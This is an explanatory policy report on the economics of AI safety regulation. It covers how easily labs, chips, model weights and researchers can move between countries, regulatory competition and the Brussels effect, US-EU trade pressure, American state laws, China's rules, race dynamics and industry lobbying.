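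These answers are about AI in the workplace, so they don't show how much people would pay for protection against catastrophic accidents. The reported questions also didn't cover whether people wanted another country to restrict its developers. Respondents supported governance beyond the national level about as much as national governance, but they were divided between bodies such as the EU or the OECD and global ones such as the UN.

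The survey also covers no country poorer than Poland. In other polls that Murugan and colleagues cite, people in developing economies generally trust AI more and expect more benefit from it than people in rich ones do. Workers in India or Nigeria may therefore want less regulation than the survey's respondents did, especially if a rule would delay tools they hope to use.

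## How easily do AI labs, computing power and researchers move?

Because AI capital crosses borders freely in the two-country model, foreign wages change as soon as Home adopts its rule. A real AI lab (a frontier developer) needs a legal headquarters, data centres, chips, model weights (the trained parameters), researchers and money. These move at very different speeds. The table gives rough estimates for one lab that wants to leave a country.

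| Input | Time needed | Main cost of moving | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal headquarters | Months | Tax and legal work | Customers, staff, access to chips |
| Existing data centres | Cannot move | Rent owed on the old site | The building and its grid connection |
| Planned data centres | One to several years | Delay and a new search for power | Power, permits, export licences |
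| Chips | Weeks to months | Earnings lost while they are idle | Export licences, too few finished buildings elsewhere |
| Model weights | Hours | Almost nothing | Security rules, government orders |
| Researchers | Months to years | Relocation and higher pay | Visas, families, colleagues |
| Money | Days | Very little | Long contracts |

### Headquarters, money and model weights

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its business to investors before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists it as a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco. It could create a new parent company in Vienna within months. But US tax law would generally still treat that parent as American if Anthropic's existing shareholders owned at least 80 percent of it and the company did little business in Austria. If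 Anthropic instead sold its whole business to a foreign company, the US would tax the gain at 21 percent. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so the tax could exceed $300 billion.

Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore attracting Anthropic (Toma, 2026, *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*). Toma, a management consultant, thinks that moving the company would change little, because it would still depend on American chips and cloud providers. He puts the American share of the world's frontier AI computing power at about three quarters. A government that controls even one essential input can put pressure on a lab wherever its head office is. This argument holds as long as no other country can supply comparable chips in large numbers.

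A lab also wants to stay close to its customers. The US accounted for nearly two thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and 47 percent of its sales went through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies also invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

Money can move within days unless a lab has already promised it to someone. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029. At full capacity, the SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue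 of $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by 30 June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic therefore owns little that it would have to abandon if it left, but it would still owe rent for years.

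Model weights are the easiest to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. Labs keep weights under tight security, mainly to prevent theft. A Biden-era rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Weights are also of little use in a country without enough chips to run them.

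### When is it worth moving a chip?

Suppose a chip earns the same amount every day of a four-year life, and moving it abroad takes it out of service for 90 days. The move then costs about 6 percent of the chip's lifetime earnings, plus shipping and space in a new building.

If a safety rule costs 10 percent of what the chip earns at home, the move pays only if the chip has more than 900 days left, because the 90 days of earnings lost to the move are 10 percent of 900 days' earnings. At 1 percent, which is closer to today's compliance costs, the chip would need to last another 9,000 days, or almost 25 years. Current safety rules therefore give nobody a reason to move chips that are already running.

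Existing data centres stay where they are, but their owners can rent them to someone else if a lab leaves. A company ordering new chips can send them to any country that offers power, a building and a licence. Companies keep buying more chips each year and old ones wear out, so most of the computing power in use in 2030 will probably be in data centres that are still unfinished.

### The data-centre disputes of autumn 2026

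In autumn 2026, several governments and many American voters tried to influence where companies build data centres, but none of the main disputes was about preventing AI accidents.

On 6 October, Finland's licensing agency told a Google subsidiary to stop clearing land at two planned sites, Muhos and Kajaani, by 23 October. The environmental assessments were unfinished, according to Qazinform's *Finland orders Google unit to halt work at 2 planned data centers*. CNews' *Под угрозой крупнейшая инвестиция Google в Европе* (2026) reports that the subsidiary had already felled about 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani. Google admitted to CNBC that it had fallen short of its own standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Finland orders Google to stop work on two AI data centers*. The agency allowed planning and surveys to continue.

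The two sites belong to a plan worth at least €13 billion for 2027 and 2028, Google's largest single investment in Europe. As part of the deal, Google agreed to buy up to half of the electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant for 22 years. A contract like that ties a company to a country before the data centre exists. Google chose Finland even though, according to Verkkouutiset's *Yle*, it had said in 2025 that a planned rise in the electricity tax on data centres was making it reconsider where to build.

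Opponents of data centres in the US blocked 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's IPO filing listed this opposition as a business risk and described it as "more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Most of the data centres Anthropic uses are in the US. The company said it was expanding abroad to depend less on them, citing moratoriums, regulatory changes affecting data centres and power failures, TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports.

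On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures about data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures cap a site's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so such a cap effectively bans them. State law often protects projects that already have permits, and owners of finished data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they face fewer new competitors.

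Democrats won control of Congress. Texas and Georgia elected governors who had campaigned partly on pausing data-centre construction, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the US by 2030.

Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45 percent of planned American data centres. Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant Sunnucks interviewed, says that 26 percent of 633 gigawatts of planned capacity is in states whose new governor wants an immediate halt. But 633 gigawatts is not far below the country's peak electricity demand, so companies will leave much of it unbuilt. Kazanov expects them to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before they go abroad.

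On 4 November, Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028 (Reuters, *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*). Sunnucks cites the announcement as a sign that American resistance is pushing companies abroad. The election the day before can't have caused the investment, because Google had already announced a $160 million water project for the plan on 2 November (Infobae, *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos*, 2026). Earlier American opposition may have contributed, but Google had been investing in Malaysia since at least 2024.

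Malaysia's deputy prime minister told parliament in July that data centres would use a third of the country's energy by 2035, and the government said it would approve only projects with enough electricity and water. Denmark has paused new grid connections for data centres after requests reached 60 gigawatts, more than eight times the country's peak demand. A company that leaves Ohio because of a power cap may therefore have to wait for power elsewhere.

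On 20 November, President Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He said this was because China would take them all, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. Business Today's *'Tremendous tax'* notes that he did not say whether the tax would cover existing sites, and that American cloud companies need some foreign data centres to comply with laws on where data must stay. Companies can only treat the tax as a risk until it has a rate and a legal basis.

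### The November chip rule

Four days before Trump's threat, the Commerce Department published new export controls, which took effect on 19 November. They target Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips but rent them in other countries. Anyone who supplies such chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre gives companies from China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while a frontier lab may use a hundred thousand or more.

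The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they report their shipments every month (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

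The exemption gives labs a reason to keep their headquarters in the US. Google can equip its Malaysian data centres without a licence because its parent company is American. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Vienna, it would lose the exemption in all five countries.

The rule can also affect chips after they have left the US. A foreign data centre that already serves the restricted companies has 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has this authority, because the department previously advised that its controls did not cover renting out computing power. A court might therefore narrow the rule.

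### How fast did bitcoin miners leave China?

China's 2021 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining shows how quickly computing power can move when staying is illegal. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised machines that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger. The government announced the crackdown in May, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from 46 percent in April to zero in July. Between April and August, the American share rose from 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. Bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell by 38 percent in June and returned to its earlier level around the end of the year.

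China's share never actually fell to zero. By September, the centre's estimate was back at 22 percent, probably because many miners had stayed and hidden their location for a while. These figures suggest that China lost about half its share. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity and cut miners off in early 2022.

AI computing would move more slowly than cryptocurrency mining did. A mining machine needs only cheap power and a basic internet connection, and it can run in a shipping container. AI training needs many thousands of chips linked by very fast connections, in a building with heavy cooling. Miners also didn't need American licences to bring their machines to Texas, and they had no customers to consider.

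Miners also had a stronger incentive to move, even if it took months, because the ban eliminated all their legal income in China rather than 1 percent of it. If the US banned AI training, other countries would have to find room for up to three quarters of the world's frontier computing power, compared with 46 percent of mining, a much simpler industry.

### Where do AI researchers go?

The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth of these researchers in 2022, 42 percent worked in the US and 28 percent in China. But 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and only 18 percent in the US, so many had moved at least once, usually early in their careers. Top researchers were becoming less mobile, as the share working outside their home country fell from 55 percent in 2019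 to 42 percent in 2022.

Researchers who settle in the US tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. None of these figures measures a response to safety rules, and the patterns may not hold if American immigration policy gets stricter. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B visas, the main American visas for skilled workers. A frontier lab can afford that for a top researcher much more easily than a university can.

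The American limits on stem-cell funding are the closest comparison for research. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to estimate that American scientists published 35 to 40 percent less than they would have without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, thanks mainly to elite American universities and to Americans who worked with foreign partners. California voters also approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. The study didn't measure emigration, but the recovery suggests that many scientists found other money or partners without leaving the country.

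AI research might fall by less than stem-cell research did, because Bush withdrew public money that many university scientists depended on, whereas a safety rule adds a cost for companies with large private funds. But an AI lab has a stronger reason to go abroad, because it can't avoid a development-based rule by changing investors, while a stem-cell scientist could avoid Bush's restriction by finding another funder at home.

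### Can a lab effectively leave?

A lab has effectively left a country if it can keep building equally capable models without having to follow that country's safety rules. Moving its head office may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

If the US required months of testing before any large training run in the country, a lab could keep its researchers in San Francisco and rent chips in Finland, because a researcher can start a training run on another continent from a laptop. The switch might take weeks or months if enough chips were available there. But spare capacity on that scale is scarce, so a frontier lab would probably have to wait a year or more for new data centres.

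Congress could make leaving much harder by applying the rule to every company with its headquarters or research staff in the US, wherever it trains. A lab that wanted to leave would then have to move its staff and legal home as well as its training. It would lose its chip exemption and might face a large tax bill, and Washington could refuse to license its chips. If Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centres became law, it would discourage even the simpler move of renting chips abroad. A leading American lab could therefore hardly escape a determined US government within a few years.

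Development-based rules are much easier to escape in a small country such as Austria than in the US, especially for a developer that already rents its chips from an American cloud company. That developer can move its training by changing a contract, and its staff may need to move only if the rule covers them too.

An AI lab can't escape a rule based on where it sells by moving its chips, staff or headquarters. Anthropic would have to give up nearly two thirds of its sales to escape such a rule in the United States.

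Complying with safety rules is usually worthwhile for a lab even in a small market. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs €1.41 million for a very large model. A lab that keeps half of its revenue after the cost of serving customers would cover this with about €2.8 million in revenue from that country. A long delay before sale costs more, but the lab can release the model elsewhere in the meantime and lose only that country's sales.

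## Do governments weaken safety rules to keep AI firms, or can large markets export them?

A developer can avoid a rule on training by training abroad, but it can avoid a rule on sales only by giving up customers in that market. This difference underlies two opposing predictions about what governments will do. Under regulatory competition, each government loosens its rules to attract or keep investment, until all of them are laxer than they would have chosen together. Under the Brussels effect, a government with a large market sets a strict rule, and companies follow it everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several.

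Both ideas are older than AI. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel contrasted a "Delaware effect", named after the state whose accommodating company law attracts many American firms, with a "California effect", named after the state whose strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states.

A game with invented numbers shows why the type of rule matters. Two similar countries each choose a strict or a lax rule. A strict rule costs its own country 1 in compliance and makes both countries safer, which is worth 2 to each. If only one country is strict and developers can escape its rule by moving, investment worth 2 moves to the lax one. The table shows one country's result.

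| | Both strict | Strict, other lax | Lax, other strict | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can escape the rule by moving | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| The rule covers every seller | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When developers can avoid a rule by moving, each country does better by being lax, whatever the other does. Both therefore get a payoff of 0, although each would get 3 if both were strict. If the rule covers every seller, no investment moves and each country does better by being strict. The race in the first row also occurs only if investment brings the host country some extra gain, such as tax revenue. In Oates and Schwab's model, a government that levies no tax on capital gains nothing by weakening its rules to attract more of it.

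### When do companies follow one market's rules everywhere?

Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the Brussels effect, sets several conditions for it. The market must be too big for companies to give up, and its government must be willing to write strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must apply based on where customers are, since customers rarely move abroad to escape them. It must also be costly to make several versions of the product. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), companies that already comply with the strictest rule then lobby other governments to adopt it, because their spending on compliance now keeps competitors out.

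The EU easily meets the condition on market size. Whether AI is costly to make in several versions depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year in Europe and $40 billion elsewhere, and Europe requires a filter that annoys some customers. Using the filter worldwide would cost the lab 1 percent of its sales outside Europe, or $400 million, while a separate European version would cost $100 million, so the lab would make the separate version. A company can easily treat one country differently, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it blocked ChatGPT only in Italy.

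Tests and security measures are hard to limit to one market. A lab that tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon can use the result in every country, and it can't protect the model's weights from theft only for Europeans. Europe's rules are therefore most likely to spread where they concern the model itself. A lab could still respond to a bad test result differently in different countries.

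In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act. They tentatively expected parts of it to spread beyond the EU, especially through large American companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### A game between governments and developers

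*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models evasion and the Brussels effect in a single game. A government moves first and decides whether to regulate companies' activities on its territory. It normally starts at home, where its own inspectors and courts make a rule easier to enforce.

Companies then either comply or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers in the country. For example, Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then also offered the service to Europeans. A car maker would find this harder, since customs officers can stop a car at the border.

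In the third move, the government tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad. Congress extended US law this way in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act now requires American companies to hand over such data wherever they store it. A company that can't evade a rule and finds compliance too expensive can leave the market. A country may therefore end up with no rule, general compliance, or a mix of compliance and evasion, or it may lose some products.

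When companies can choose among several countries, they can also reward a government for lax rules by bringing it jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which they say kept lowering taxes and regulatory demands as technology companies settled there, while other EU countries suffered the consequences. Under the AI Act, EU countries can't use lax enforcement to attract developers of general-purpose models, because the European Commission itself enforces the duties for those models wherever in the EU a developer has its office.

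The worldwide outcome depends on how strongly governments disagree and on how much companies lose by making several versions:

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Conflicting rules are costly, and governments can settle their differences | Review of company mergers |
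| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Several versions are costly, and no other government insists on its own rule | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation among allies. They doubt that Europe can export its rules, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. This forecast is hard to refute because almost any mixture of rules would fit it. Their game-theoretic model has no numbers, so it can't be used to work out how much disagreement would cause fragmentation. The forecast also covers privacy, copyright and chips, and governments may well disagree less about testing for biological weapons than about who may use their citizens' data.

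### Why did Europe postpone part of its AI Act?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law also added new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, so it is a less clear case of regulatory competition than it first appears.

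The official reasons are believable, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but they aren't the only ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the reform was about reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the reform too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

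Fear that frontier developers would leave explains little of the EU's softer line, because a developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco must still follow the Act if it sells in Europe. The postponed duties also fall largely on companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, and the EU left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Its power to fine the providers of those models began on schedule, a week after the Omnibus took effect. The EU seems to have worried more about costs for European businesses and access to the best products. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* links the softer line to Europe's wish to attract start-ups and gain access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

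### Who signed the code, and which products stayed out of Europe?

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is a better test of Europe's influence over frontier developers. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

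*AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'* (Bertuzzi and Miller, 2026) attributes the compliance to the size and profitability of the European market. That is probably right, but it shows only that companies follow European rules in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they would probably be doing much of what they now do worldwide even without it.

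Some companies held products back instead. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple and Meta, which kept new AI models out of Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both cases had more to do with other European laws than with the AI Act. Apple pointed to the Digital Markets Act in 2024 and brought its AI features to European iPhones the following spring. Meta was in a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data. These delays and partial withdrawals hurt European customers more than they reduced safety in Europe.

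In an opinion piece, FII Institute (2026) cites an unnamed survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and Britain reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so if British developers reported similar delays, the Act can't be the main cause.

An AI developer can still put pressure on a government by withholding a product. If a lab with a much better model than its competitors delays releasing it in Europe, hospitals and banks there will have to wait, and they will complain to their politicians. The threat is to firms that use AI, so it works even if no developer has an office in Europe.

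### American pressure on European digital rules

A large market that sets conditions for foreign sellers also risks retaliation from their government. In July 2026, American lawmakers asked President Trump to investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted him to use Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Trump soon said the United States would investigate and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

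Four months later, that investigation had apparently not begun. On 28 November, the conservative website Townhall was still urging Trump to open it formally (*Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026). Trump has also threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

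The most concrete measure so far also uses Section 301, but over a different complaint, excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on EU goods. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that the rate could rise to 20 percent if Washington finds consultations or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings start in January 2027. The EU rejects the accusation and expects the United States to respect the 15 percent ceiling in their 2025 trade deal (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

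Washington could use the higher rate to pressure the EU over its digital rules. Townhall says that the EU promised in 2025 not to make American technology companies pay fees to European telecom networks, and that a European Parliament committee took up draft changes in November that would allow such fees. Washington could treat the changes as a broken commitment.

The EU exports roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so raising tariffs by five percentage points would add about €25 billion a year in duties, part of which American buyers would pay. By The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs, that sum would cover more than 17,000 very large models. In the game at the start of this section, suppose the strict country's rule covers every seller and the other country is lax. A tariff that takes 2 from the strict country's result then lowers it from 1 to −1. Tariffs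 can therefore restart the race that a sales-based rule would otherwise prevent.

So far, Washington has mainly targeted competition law, platform law, fines and taxes. Its pressure may have encouraged the Omnibus, which was already under way before the July threats, but nobody has shown that it did. The pressure hasn't stopped enforcement of the safety duties, since the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents this autumn.

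### American states that copy each other

California, New York and Illinois have made their AI laws more alike, with similar thresholds and reporting requirements, and have not loosened them to lure developers from one another. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the process "reverse federalism," in which the country gets a national standard in practice if enough big states pass nearly the same law.

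A third state law adds little to a developer's costs if the developer can send Illinois roughly the same documents as California. A single framework is also cheaper than three, so developers have a reason to want the laws to match. Lancieri and colleagues call this harmonisation. It also has some of Vogel's California effect, because California, where most leading labs work, provided the model. The copying has even tightened the rules in one respect, since Illinois adopted the yearly audit that New York had dropped.

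Still, these laws are a weak test of regulatory competition. They cost frontier developers too little to make moving worthwhile, and a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply if it kept serving customers in all three states. A state would learn much sooner whether developers leave if it banned large training runs on its territory.

California came closer to such a test in 2024, when its governor vetoed a stricter safety bill. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to technology companies, which had argued that the bill would hurt innovation. OpenAI had also warned in a public letter that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. In his veto message, the governor objected instead that the bill targeted the largest models regardless of how risky their use was. Warnings about relocation were thus part of the campaign against the bill, but their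 effect on the veto is uncertain. A year later the governor signed SB 53, which requires less of developers.

### Binding rules in China

Chinese AI developers caught up quickly with American ones after China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, which suggests that strict rules don't necessarily drive AI development away or halt it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Even so, on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

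This shows that binding rules are compatible with rapid growth, though Chinese developers might have grown even faster without them. The process also seems to have become easier after ERNIE Bot, with most leading models clearing it within weeks once the paperwork was standardised.

China loosened its rules before they took effect. The final version dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate, but it kept the security assessments and the political controls on content. Reuters reported at the time that Beijing wanted to support the development of generative AI. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, likewise thinks China is lenient in order to give its own firms an advantage. Nobody in these accounts mentions a fear that Baidu would leave. A company that serves the Chinese public has little to gain by moving, and the government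 can block its service.

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, praised Trump for revoking President Biden's AI order. He said the order had burdened American companies and that Biden had not asked whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". Sacks overlooked China's rules, which had by then been in force for more than a year.

### Do governments fear that developers will leave?

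Britain is the best example of a government holding back on regulation to protect investment. It delayed a planned AI bill, and Abiri says ministers worried that overly prescriptive rules might deter investors. But the newspaper report he cites also describes plans for a more comprehensive bill, so the delay may have had more than one cause.

Companies do warn that they might move abroad, but often over issues other than safety rules. In 2025 Anthropic told the American government that developers might have to relocate overseas if they couldn't get enough electricity. In a consultation about copyright, OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go where the law encouraged model training. In one survey, 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters, and the submission that reported this stressed shortages of capital and skilled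 staff.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, cited by Abiri, found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness, which suggests that warnings about strict rules driving firms away are usually overstated. AI may differ, because a developer can rent chips in another country more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace. But compliance costs are currently so low that AI developers have hardly any reason to move.

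Governments have been much more open about another motive, keeping up with a rival country. Trump's order of January 2025 committed the United States to "global AI dominance". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A government with this motive may weaken a rule even when no developer can escape it by moving, because it fears slower progress at home more than losing developers.

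### Does deregulating for advantage make everyone less safe?

Abiri calls the idea of winning the race first and dealing with safety later the "regulation sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules slow developers considerably, and being first brings more security than hasty development destroys. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

On the first point, he cites the shrinking American lead, falling costs and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. On the second, he gives examples of regulators that became faster without giving up their checks. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and gave it deadlines. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent.

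These examples are about drugs and finance, and some of his other evidence is even further from AI, such as a survey about digital assets like cryptocurrencies in which investors asked for regulatory clarity. The 9.9-month review in the drug example is a great improvement for a medicine, but a review that long for a frontier model could outlast the whole American lead. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios.

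The third assumption is the most important. If each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, they all develop dangerous capabilities with fewer checks, and those capabilities soon spread to rivals and criminals. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that people can't control. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation". It is the outcome in which both countries are lax, except that here the governments are competing for a technological lead instead of investment.

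Those who put leadership first have a good reply, which Abiri's evidence partly supports. If rivals catch up within months, an American rule can't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long and can only determine who has it first. A careful leader could use those months to repair vulnerable software before attackers get an equally capable model. A leader can also bargain. Before any safety protocol with China had been agreed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks on one were possible only because the United States was ahead.

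The scope of this reply depends on how much time a rule takes. A yearly audit that runs alongside normal work would not shorten an eight-month lead. A three-month test before every release would cut the public lead to about five months, although the developer could use the model internally in the meantime. A duty to protect model weights against theft would help preserve the lead. The argument is therefore weak against most of the safety rules now in force, though it is strong against a long pause by one country.

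The size of the lead also affects how careful the leader can be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is about companies, but its reasoning also applies to countries. Companies have little reason to cut corners on safety unless being first brings a real advantage. In a continuing race, a company far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind. So a larger American lead could make AI safer if the government and the developers use some of that lead to take more care. Trump's rejection of new guardrails in September makes that less likely.

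## Who presses governments for or against AI safety rules?

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $200 million a year and benefit each of 200 million adults by $10 a year. The public would gain $2 billion a year and the developers would lose $1 billion, but the developers would probably have more influence on the decision. Each developer has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists and lawyers, while hardly anyone with $10 at stake will read the bill. The economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage of small groups in 1965. Five companies can agree on who pays for a campaign, and each will notice if another pays nothing.

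Workers who could lose their jobs have far more than $10 at stake, but they have a similar problem. Translators, for example, work for thousands of employers or for themselves, and each would benefit from a successful campaign even if she hadn't helped pay for it. Unions partly solve this by collecting dues, but many office workers don't belong to one.

People abroad have even less influence. They can't vote in the country that makes the rule, and American law forbids foreign nationals to give money to candidates. A large foreign company can still hire lobbyists in Washington, but a call-centre worker in Manila has to rely on her own government or on Americans who want the same rule.

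### Why would a firm support a rule that costs it money?

Firms in the same industry often disagree about regulation. When Congress considered limits on carbon emissions in 2009, the aluminium producer Alcoa supported them, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico. The political scientist Amanda Kennard explains such disagreements with a model in which two firms compete in the same way as the AI developers in the earlier duopoly. A stricter rule raises both firms' costs, but by different amounts. A firm's profit increases only if its rival's costs rise more than twice as much as its own.

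Suppose two developers each have a unit cost of 40 and earn a profit of 400. If a rule adds 2 to the first developer's unit cost and 5 to the second's, the first's profit rises to 413 and the second's falls to 300. If the rule instead adds 2 and 3, both developers lose profit, with the first's falling to 387. Slightly lower compliance costs than a rival's are therefore not enough to make a firm want regulation.

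Kennard's firms offer a politician campaign money that depends on how strict the rule is. The politician weighs the money against her own view of the best policy and chooses

strictness = her preferred strictness + ((1 − λ)/(2λ)) × (change in the firms' total profits from one more unit of strictness)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own view. Suppose her preferred strictness is 10, λ is 0.9, and another unit of strictness would cost the firms 18 in total. She then chooses 9. If one firm gains from the rule and the total loss is only 9, she chooses 9.5. A firm that wants a stricter rule can thus partly cancel its rival's influence.

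Kennard tested the idea on 8,216 listed American firms. Those whose competitors were mostly in areas that depended on coal were more likely to lobby for the 2009 bill. Firms one standard deviation higher on this measure were about 70 percent more likely to support it, relative to the average. This is a correlation, and firms in cleaner areas may also have had customers or managers who cared more about the climate. The bill passed the House but never became law, so support from some firms was not enough.

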